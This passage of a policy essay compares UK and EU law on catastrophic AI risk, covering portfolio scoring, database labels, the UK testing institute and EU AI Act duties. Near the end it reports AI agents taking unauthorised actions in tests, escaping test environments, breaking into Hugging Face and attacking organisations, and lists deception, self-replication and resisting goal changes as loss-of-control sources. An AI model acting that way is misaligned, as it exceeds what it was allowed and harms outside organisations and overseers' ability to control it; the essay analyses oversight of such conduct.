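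A law that nobody enforces is still binding, though it has little practical effect. Those it applies to have a legal duty whether or not a penalty is likely. Abbott and colleagues observe that many areas of domestic law are not closely tied to enforcement.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, lets the government request information, issue guidance and disclose noncompliance, but sets no fines or criminal penalties for companies. Prabhakar and colleagues take the Act as proof that a law can be a statute without being coercively enforced. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, which puts hard law in its top tier, finds that Japan has none for general-purpose AI. That finding fits the definition used here better, provided that a company may lawfully refuse what the government asks, because the statute would then create no duty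 to comply.

The last hard case compares a detailed guideline with a vague statute. Singapore's official guidance gives companies specific practices for governing AI, which they are free to ignore. A statute that said only that AI must be safe would be binding, but it is much less clear which of the two would do more to change a company's behaviour.

Schuett and colleagues argue that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, though they can encourage box-ticking, while broad principles cost more to enforce. They favour starting with principles, partly because they think developers are best placed to work out new safety practices, but they also want regulators and outside experts to monitor developers' compliance closely. Without that scrutiny, a company would largely decide for itself what the statute required, as Abbott and colleagues say states usually do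 with vague international norms.

### A framework for scoring whole portfolios

Prabhakar and colleagues propose scoring a government's AI portfolio, meaning everything it has on AI as of a chosen date, including laws, strategies, budgets and guidance. Evaluators use 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and economic and social benefit. Each criterion has one or more sub-criteria, which evaluators score from 1 (no provision) to 5 (a comprehensive provision). If they cannot tell whether a provision exists, they mark it "not scorable", so that a government that publishes little does not automatically look like one that has done nothing.

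Legal force has its own sub-criterion because a recommendation and an enforceable duty can describe the same conduct. A strategy document scores 1, voluntary guidance 2, a tool with limited binding force 3, a binding regulation or executive order 4, and a comprehensive statute with strong penalties 5. The EU and South Korean acts would each receive a 5 and Singapore's guidance a 2. Prabhakar and colleagues stress that a higher score does not mean a better policy. The scores also do not measure how long a policy will last. An executive order gets the same 4 as a binding regulation, although a new president can revoke an order on the first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's.

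Adding up the scores almost erases the difference that the sub-criterion records. The default total gives each category a weight of 20% and divides it equally below that level. Legal force is one of four sub-criteria within one of the six criteria on feasibility, so its share of the total is

0.20 × 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/120, or about 0.8%.

Replacing voluntary guidance with a comprehensive statute therefore raises the score for legal force from 2 to 5, but adds only 3/120 = 0.025 points to a total that runs from 1 to 5. The scores for monitoring and penalties would probably rise as well, but each also has a weight of just 1/120. The sub-criterion on risks from advanced AI has a weight of 1/75, or about 1.3%, so legal force and coverage of advanced AI together make up little more than 2% of the total. Prabhakar and colleagues advise readers to begin with the category results, and they allow other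 weights if evaluators declare them in advance. That advice is essential when the question is about binding duties on catastrophic risk.

The framework assesses only what is written, not how well a government enforces its rules or what they achieve. It can therefore overrate a carefully drafted law with weak enforcement and underrate soft law that companies follow. Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet scored any complete portfolio, leaving that to later work with several independent evaluators.

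### What dataset labels can hide

Arnold and colleagues (2024) introduced AGORA, a Georgetown database, to help people track and understand AI laws, standards and norms. The database sorts documents by status, but the statuses don't show whether a law is enforced. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for AGORA lists three: proposed, enacted and defunct. "Enacted" covers a document that is final and "is in or will be entering into effect", so a law that starts in two years gets the same label as one that courts apply every day.

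The labels work worst for documents that are not laws. AGORA treats the Chinese ambassador's July 2023 speech to the Security Council as a bill and marks it "subject to change", although the speech has already been given. AGORA's record of the White House promises, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), describes them as "enacted by a private-sector company".

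AGORA's record of Biden's order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), is no clearer. It lists the order's status as "proposed and/or enacted" but "now defunct", which would fit a bill that never passed just as well as an order that was once in force. It also lists the order as applying primarily to the government. This is formally correct, because the order instructed officials, but one of those instructions was to make companies report. The record of the Chinese regulation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), has a simpler fault, because it gives July 2023 as the date of enactment and July 2024 as the date of proposal.

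A researcher who searched for enacted documents would therefore find the companies' promises and the Chinese regulation but miss the executive order. Larger counts have the same weakness. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to sort AGORA's documents into hard law, soft law and other. It found that 43% of the "hard law" was enacted, 46% was defunct and the rest was proposed, so more than half currently binds nobody. The coverage scores that Hung and colleagues use do not solve this problem, because they measure how fully a document covers a risk, and a failed bill can cover it as fully as a statute.

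### Why a single stringency score misleads

Suppose one country bans a long list of content from chatbots and closes services that break the rule. Another requires developers of very capable models to report the results of tests for dangerous abilities. On a scale from 1 to 5, the content rule might get 5 for severity and 1 for addressing catastrophe, while the reporting rule might get 2 and 4, so both would average 3.

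Other formulas give different results for the same two rules. Multiplying the scores puts the reporting rule ahead, 8 to 5. Averaging them with double weight on severity puts the content rule ahead, 3.7 to 2.7. The steps on such a scale are also not necessarily equal in size, as Prabhakar and colleagues say of their own scale, so any average is rough.

It is better to keep the scores separate. The study of twenty middle powers similarly records the strongest instrument in each area of governance, with a colour for its legal force and a letter for whether it covers AI generally or only within a sector. For catastrophic risk, the separate scores should cover how strongly a duty binds and whether it targets that risk.

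China's 2023 measures require a security assessment for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", and they exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. A model that could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction but was never offered to the public would therefore fall outside the Chinese measures, yet it could fall within the definition in Biden's 2023 order. A single stringency score would probably still rate China's rules as much stricter, because Chinese regulators can suspend a service, while the American order only required companies to report.

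## The United Kingdom: extinction warnings and a testing institute without a statute

Britain's 2023 response to AI risk created no legal duties for AI companies. It consisted of a warning from the prime minister, principles for regulators, and a public institute that tests AI models when their developers agree. Whether this was neglect depends on what the warning committed the government to do and how much the institute can do without legal powers.

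### The speech at the Royal Society

In a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that terrorists and criminals could exploit it (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak, 2023). He said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely through "super intelligence", a term that usually means AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. The government published its own analysis of the risks the same day, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies.

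He then read out the May statement on extinction, as von der Leyen had done in September. The word "extinction" occurs nowhere else in the speech, so his best-known warning was a quotation he endorsed, though the sentence about losing control was his own. He covered all three catastrophic dangers in one speech, unlike his foreign secretary at the Security Council in July.

Sunak also hedged his warning. He said that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen. These hedges concerned probability and timing, and his case for acting did not depend on a high probability. He argued that even if the risks were unlikely, the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act, especially when the technology's biggest developers were giving the warnings themselves.

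The funding he listed gives a rough idea of his priorities: £100 million for a taskforce on AI safety, another £100 million for AI in the treatment of incurable diseases, almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and £2.5 billion for quantum computers. The taskforce accounts for about 3% of the total, although safety researchers could presumably use the supercomputer too.

### The argument for understanding first

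The part of the speech that matters most for the law is an argument in five steps:

1. Catastrophe from AI is unlikely, but it would be so serious that leaders must act.
2. At present only the developers test their models for safety. They do not always understand what the models could do, and they are competing to build the best ones fastest.
3. Somebody else must therefore check their work, and only governments can properly assess risks to national security.
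4. The government should always presume in favour of innovation, and it cannot write sensible laws about something it does not yet fully understand.
5. The state should therefore learn to test models itself, and should not "rush to regulate".

The fourth step contains two separate reasons, and both are weaker than they first appear. A good enough reason can overcome a presumption in favour of innovation, and the risk of losing control of AI completely seems like a plausible one. Sunak did not explain why that risk was not enough, or what would have been.

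Ignorance is an argument against some laws but not others. Legislators need to know which tests reveal danger before they can specify which ones a model must pass, and in 2023 nobody knew much about that. But they can require developers to hand over a model for examination knowing only that they lack information. Biden sought developers' test results in his order four days later, without first deciding which results would be acceptable. A similar duty in Britain would have reduced the ignorance that Sunak gave as his reason for waiting.

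Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, went further on the day of the speech. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), he called the idea that we do not understand AI "overly bleak" and pointed to a large body of research on its social and ethical risks. He also said that legislators had often set rules for technologies they could not foresee, as with the EU's data protection directive of 1995 and laws against discrimination. This argument is convincing for privacy and bias, where legislators can define the wrong in advance and courts can judge it afterwards, but less convincing for an engineered pandemic. A court's remedy would come too late, so legislators would need a way to identify dangerous models beforehand, which requires the technical knowledge that Sunak said was missing.

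The third step is also in tension with the fifth. Sunak said that the country should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". Outside testing can do better only if companies submit their models and a bad result has some consequence. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer can choose not to submit a model, or can release it after a terrible result. Sunak's answer was that companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access", and he was right that testing could begin without a statute. But he had also said that competition pushes developers to hurry. If so, the same pressure will affect their decision about whether to wait for testing.

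### Principles, a taskforce and an institute

The government had already set out its general policy on AI in a white paper published in March 2023. It asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection, to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to challenge a decision. The principles had no statutory force. Ministers expected to require regulators to take account of them later, but that duty would not have applied to developers. The approach suited a hospital's diagnostic software better than a general-purpose model, for which no single regulator was responsible.

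The government relied on expertise for the most capable models. According to the OECD, an intergovernmental body, a Foundation Model Taskforce (named for another term for general-purpose models) began work in April 2023, and the AI Safety Institute grew out of it after the Bletchley summit. Sunak said the taskforce's £100 million was more than any other country had spent on AI safety. He promised the institute would test new models for everything from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all". The OECD describes the institute as the first government-backed body of its kind and the template for later ones in the US, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore.

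### What a developer could refuse

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the clearest account of what the institute could not do in November 2026. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety and states that the institute "is not a regulator". Six of the gaps show what a developer could lawfully refuse.

| What the government might ask a developer to do | What the committee found |
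|---|---|
| Provide a model for testing | No statutory power to obtain access |
| Let outsiders check its safety claims | No independent verification |
| Show before release that a model is safe | No requirement for such evidence |
| Limit how its own staff use an unreleased model | Insufficient controls |
| Report a serious incident | No mandatory reporting |
| Delay or withdraw a model | No power to restrict or halt its use |

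Parliament had passed no law on frontier AI since 2023, so a developer could have refused the same requests or disputed the institute's findings when Sunak was prime minister. The committee notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about how safe a model is.

Other laws still applied. In a Commons exchange on 20 May 2026, reproduced by Westminster Brief, a minister listed regulations that cover AI at the point of use and new powers to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content. These obligations are binding but not specific to advanced AI, so a company could comply with all of them without telling the government that its newest model was good at designing pathogens.

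In autumn 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the UK had already effectively banned superintelligence, partly because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and partly because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that the minister was overstating the position. A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks being sued by the work's owners, which is not the same as a prohibition. Even that risk may not apply to a model trained abroad. The picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim about training from its lawsuit against Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

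### Does testing count as action?

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, criticised the British approach for its lack of law. In responses collected by the University of Oxford, she recommended that politicians read *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a book on how the US came to regulate cars, and drew the lesson that no industry can regulate itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on data and AI, made a similar case in July 2026. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), it credited the government's testing institute with world-class technical capacity, but found it dependent on companies' cooperation and disconnected from any regulator who could act on the results. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a regulator able to compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when harm appears.

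Other Oxford critics wanted regulation but thought that Sunak was worrying about the wrong things. Matthias Holweg of the business school called fears about existential risk misplaced and wanted checks on systems that decide who gets a loan or a school place. Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer, doubted that thinking about long-term risks without data would achieve much. Mittelstadt was relieved that the government's published reports paid more attention to near-term harms than he had expected. These comments are evidence that Britain lacked AI regulation, but they are poor evidence that it neglected catastrophic risks, since the critics thought those risks were getting too much attention.

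Narayan (2026) made the best defence of building expertise first, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He recalled that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills of the Industrial Revolution, but that these achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills. This history supports him on the need for expertise, but the Factory Act also gave the inspectors the right to enter a mill without the owner's consent. The institute has over a hundred technical experts but no comparable right of entry.

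The institute has nonetheless done practical work. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and with model-testing software that other governments' institutes now use, including the American one. Some of its results bear directly on loss of control. Over four days in July 2026, the institute ran 122 cybersecurity tests with AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that agents reached real systems outside the tests. The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

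A legislature would need findings like these to write rules about such behaviour, so the institute's work seems to count as action on catastrophic risk. However, others can stop that work. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute regained access after 17 days.

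The US government intervened, whereas critics had mostly imagined a company refusing. A British statute might not have helped much, because a company facing a British order and a conflicting US request could have kept the model out of Britain altogether.

### From a promised law to a clause in a cyber bill

The Labour Party won the general election of July 2024 after promising binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, said only that ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation. The government delayed the bill again early in 2025, as Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported. At about the same time, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The OECD describes this as a widening of the institute's remit beyond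 its original work on frontier models to include AI-enabled cyberattacks and other hostile uses.

By 2026 the government had dropped the promise from its legislative programme. The King's Speech of 13 May announced 37 bills, and Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* found no plan among them for further regulation of AI. One bill would temporarily relax existing rules so that businesses could test AI products.

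Sunak had put superintelligence among the least likely cases, but in his speech of 12 October 2026 Narayan said that "we cross the threshold into the age of super intelligence", and he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), issued the same day, reports that his message to developers who cannot adequately control a system's risks is "do not release the system", though no law required them to comply.

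The nearest thing to an obligation was in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities, not to regulate AI. Howse (2026) reports in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that in early September ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. The Cabinet Office said in October that it would explore using the bill and related rules against loss of control over AI, and look at how companies could report near misses.

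The government then tabled a new clause. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and penalise those that refuse. She opposes the clause and complained that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine it, so her reading may be the widest available. Even on that reading, the clause would cover a developer because an energy company or data centre uses its model, however dangerous the model is. It could therefore cover a fairly harmless model in a power station but not an alarming one that its developer kept in-house.

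On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It recommended several measures, including an international convention and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

### Access as a reason not to legislate

Ministers have since said they want to use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree common safeguards with other countries before introducing an AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In a BBC interview on 6 December 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law on frontier AI, saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away, as Corbett reports in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026). He also opposed making independent tests before release a legal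 duty, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026). The head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had just called for such tests to become the norm.

Reynolds said that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law, and that no single country could pass such a law on its own. This reason is different from Sunak's and more durable, because Sunak's applied only until the government understood the models well enough. By 2026 the institute had been testing them for three years. The change does not prove that Sunak was insincere, since another party is now in office and the US has become a less predictable partner. But a lack of understanding can hardly be the main reason Britain has no frontier AI law today, so it is reasonable to wonder how much it explained the lack of one in 2023.

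In 2023 Sunak presented privileged access to AI models as a way to learn enough to make good rules. Three years later, that access has also become an argument for keeping the system voluntary. Constantin cites a report in *The Guardian* that officials fear the institute could lose its early access to American models if the government creates a new regulator.

How much it would lose is uncertain. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, even though most leading developers have their headquarters in the US or China. The best available figures come from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank. Smith reports that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The EU has a binding law for these models and the UK does not, so the four-point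 difference is evidence against the fear that a statute would cut a country off. However, Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a company would give up less by leaving it. The figures also cover only the release of finished models, and a developer could keep selling those in Britain while no longer showing the institute its unreleased ones.

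## The European Union: binding duties under the name of systemic risk

The EU passed binding law on advanced AI, which successive British governments put off. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to look for and reduce large-scale dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Companies that fail to do so can be fined. But none of these duties applied in 2023, and the Act's term for the dangers, "systemic risk", is broad enough to cover both an engineered pandemic and the mass spread of false news.

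### How models entered a law about uses

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by use. It banned a few uses and imposed strict rules on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because the same model can sort job applications, write poems and explain how a virus spreads, and its developer may never learn which of these a customer wants. In December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, the member states agreed on a version of the bill that mentioned general-purpose AI but left most of the detail to later rules.

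Parliament went much further. On 14 June 2023 it adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and added duties for providers of "foundation models" of any size. Before releasing a model, a provider would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have had to give the model appropriate levels of several qualities, including "corrigibility", which Parliament did not define. AI safety researchers use that word for the property of a system that lets people correct it or switch it off, but Parliament may only have meant that errors should be easy to fix.

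Spain, which chaired the Council that autumn, proposed stricter duties only for the most capable models. In November France, Germany and Italy objected even to that. Their joint paper called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, so the Act should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. Parliament's negotiators had already walked out of one meeting over the issue.

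The three governments had a good argument about discrimination. A model that favours applicants from certain postcodes harms nobody until an employer or bank relies on it, and that employer or bank is well placed to check the results. The argument is much weaker for catastrophe. If a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the danger comes from what the model can do, and no employer or bank is there to catch the problem. If a developer loses control of a model inside its own data centre, the danger arises before anyone has applied the model to anything.

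Commercial interests also played a part. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, young companies that hoped to compete with the American developers, lobbied against the rules. Days after the deal, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it would no longer produce or invent.

The deal of 8 December gave each side something. All providers of general-purpose models took on fairly light duties on documentation and copyright, but only those whose models pose systemic risk took on safety duties. Open-source developers, such as Mistral at the time, were exempt from most of the light duties but not from the safety ones. The deal also kept the codes that the three governments wanted, but as a way to comply with binding rules rather than a replacement for them.

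None of this bound developers in 2023. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) dates enactment to 13 March 2024, the day of Parliament's vote, but the Act itself is dated 13 June. It entered into force that August, and the duties for general-purpose models applied only from 2 August 2025, almost twenty months after the December 2023 deal. With that deal, the EU had still shown a serious intention to legislate, which Britain had not.

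### From the definition to the fine

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the products that other companies build on a model.

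High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This standard is relative, so a model that could help somebody make a weapon in 2025 might fall far behind the most advanced models by 2028 and no longer have "high-impact" capabilities, even though it would be just as dangerous.

Article 51 makes the definition easier to apply by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. A cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations a second would reach the EU threshold in about 28 hours. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, at roughly twice the EU threshold.

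*Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, counts toward the total the operations used for initial training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations for initial training, 1.5 × 10²⁴ for synthetic data and 1 × 10²⁴ for fine-tuning, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵. The presumption then applies, although no single stage would have triggered it. The total excludes the computation a finished model uses when it runs.

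A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite crossing it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. These two procedures matter because compute is only a proxy for risk. If the Commission could not designate models, a developer that found a way to train a dangerous model with less compute would escape the duties.

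Article 55 then imposes four duties, all in general terms.

| Duty | What the provider must do | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attacks on it | Which dangers to test for |
| Mitigate | Assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use | How much risk may remain |
| Report | Inform the authorities of serious incidents "without undue delay" | How many days that allows |
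| Secure | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately | Against which attackers |

The reporting duty has a high threshold. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a model copied itself to an outside server and did nothing more, the incident might not qualify, even though it would be one of the clearest warnings of a loss of control.

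Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the market. For a large developer, losing the European market could cost far more than the fine. These rules apply to any provider that places models on the EU market, wherever it is based.

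### What "systemic risk" covers

The definition mentions neither weapons nor loss of control. Those appear in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, and a recital helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties. The list in *Recital 110* begins with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health. It goes on to include harm to democratic processes and economic security, and "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content".

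After noting that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's life, the recital lists eight concerns that "international approaches" have identified:

- deliberate misuse, or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent"
- dangers from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, including easier access to weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- interaction with other systems and tools, such as the ability to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure
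- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harmful bias and discrimination
- disinformation and harm to privacy
- a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city", a whole field of activity or a whole community

Much of this wording came from soft law, which creates no binding duties. The phrase about control and human intent also appears in the Bletchley Declaration. Most of the other items closely follow a voluntary code for AI developers that the G7 countries published on 30 October 2023, and several of those items resemble promises that American companies had made to the White House in July. Within months, this wording had become part of the official explanation of a binding law, which suggests that the declarations of 2023 were more than talk.

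Systemic risk is arguably catastrophic risk under a more respectable name. The recital includes two of the three dangers that identify a warning of catastrophe, mass-casualty weapons and loss of control, and its item on self-copying describes a particular way of losing control. The safety duties apply only to the most capable models, which makes little sense if the main worry is discrimination, since a small and crude model can also discriminate. The European Commission's later *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also supports this reading, as it describes the duties as addressing "risks of large-scale harm" and starts its list with weapons-related incidents and loss of control.

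But the text as a whole fits a wider category better. The text sets no minimum severity, and a risk to fundamental rights can qualify even if it causes no deaths. The EU had already used "systemic risks" in its Digital Services Act of 2022, where the term covers the spread of illegal content on very large online platforms and the effects those platforms might have on elections and public health. The AI Act's references to reach and false content seem to follow that usage. The recital contains neither "extinction" nor "catastrophic", although von der Leyen had read the extinction statement to Parliament three months before the deal.

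The history of the negotiations suggests that the text was a compromise. Members of Parliament who cared about discrimination and disinformation could find both in it, and officials who worried about weapons could find those too. The three reluctant governments could be reassured that only a handful of models would fall into the category. This probably explains why the list is so mixed, but it does not settle what the words now require, because courts interpret the text that legislators adopted, including the parts that some of them accepted reluctantly.

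Systemic risk is therefore best read as a wider category that includes catastrophic risk. The duties are still targeted, because a high level of capability triggers them, and a provider that examined its model for bias but never asked whether the model could help someone make a weapon would have trouble showing that it had assessed the systemic risks. However, the Act does not rank the dangers, which is a weakness because two providers could both claim to comply while one spent nearly all its effort on disinformation and the other on biological risks.

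### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills many of the gaps that Article 55 leaves. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures against systemic risk. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

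Unlike the recital, this chapter singles out four kinds of risk that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them, though a provider must still consider whether its model creates other systemic risks. The code defines loss of control and lists possible sources, including deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and the pursuit of power.

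A signatory must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, test the model against that standard, and go ahead only if the result is acceptable. By the time it releases the model, it must send a report on the model's risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In most cases it must also let independent evaluators examine the model. The code also replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights to an outside system.

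The code brings the EU fairly close to what the Commons committee found missing in Britain. The Act gives the Commission access to models, requires incident reports and allows a model to be withdrawn, while the code adds outside verification and evidence at the time of release. But the developer still writes the standard its model must meet. A company with a high tolerance for risk could follow the procedure carefully and still release a model that a more cautious company would not, unless the Commission intervened.

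*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories of the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers the gravest dangers, and rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright, so safety was evidently not the part it found hardest to accept. Meta signed none of the code, saying at the time that it went beyond the Act, but Article 55 still binds the company.

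In an open letter to EU leaders, three non-profit groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This weakness affects signatories and non-signatories alike. The letter calls for the EU to be able to check claims about the compute a company has used and the results of its tests. Sunak had made the same complaint about companies marking their own homework, and a statute does not remove the problem if the regulator cannot check the companies' claims.

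### From duties to information requests

The obligations were binding during the first year after 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not yet formally investigate or fine providers. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists during that period. Models that were already on the market when the obligations took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so some older models may still lawfully fall short.

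Shortly before the year was up, the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It postponed the rules on high-risk uses until December 2027 and those on high-risk AI in regulated products until August 2028. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content, with effect from 2 December 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the regulation did not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models. It also expanded the AI Office's oversight powers, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

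The duties for models therefore already apply, even though three large member states tried to make them voluntary in November 2023. The rules on hiring software and similar systems still do not apply. Those rules were the core of the 2021 proposal, so the EU's original priorities would have suggested the opposite order.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines, but its resources are modest. Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and that the Commission has asked for another 38 to handle enforcement. By contrast, Britain's institute has over a hundred technical experts but no power to compel anybody. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models and not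 ignore biological risks and loss of control just because there had been no visible warning.

The AI Office also faces outside political pressure. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences. Most of the providers the AI Office would want to examine first are American.

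The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

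By then OpenAI had disclosed, in July, that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a Euronews account that both companies handed over documents voluntarily but the AI Office judged them insufficient. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page records a special meeting of the Act's expert panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents. Uuk writes that the Commission later asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

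On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By 6 December it had opened no formal proceedings against either company. The EU had asked detailed questions that the companies could not lawfully ignore, which no British authority could do, but it had not yet penalised a developer or restricted a model under these rules.

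### Whether the Act reaches a model in testing

Any investigation would face a serious legal objection, because Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He added that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping during a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reproduces his remarks and an unnamed Commission official's reply.

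The official conceded that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but argued that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, and Euronews noted that the break-in had also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

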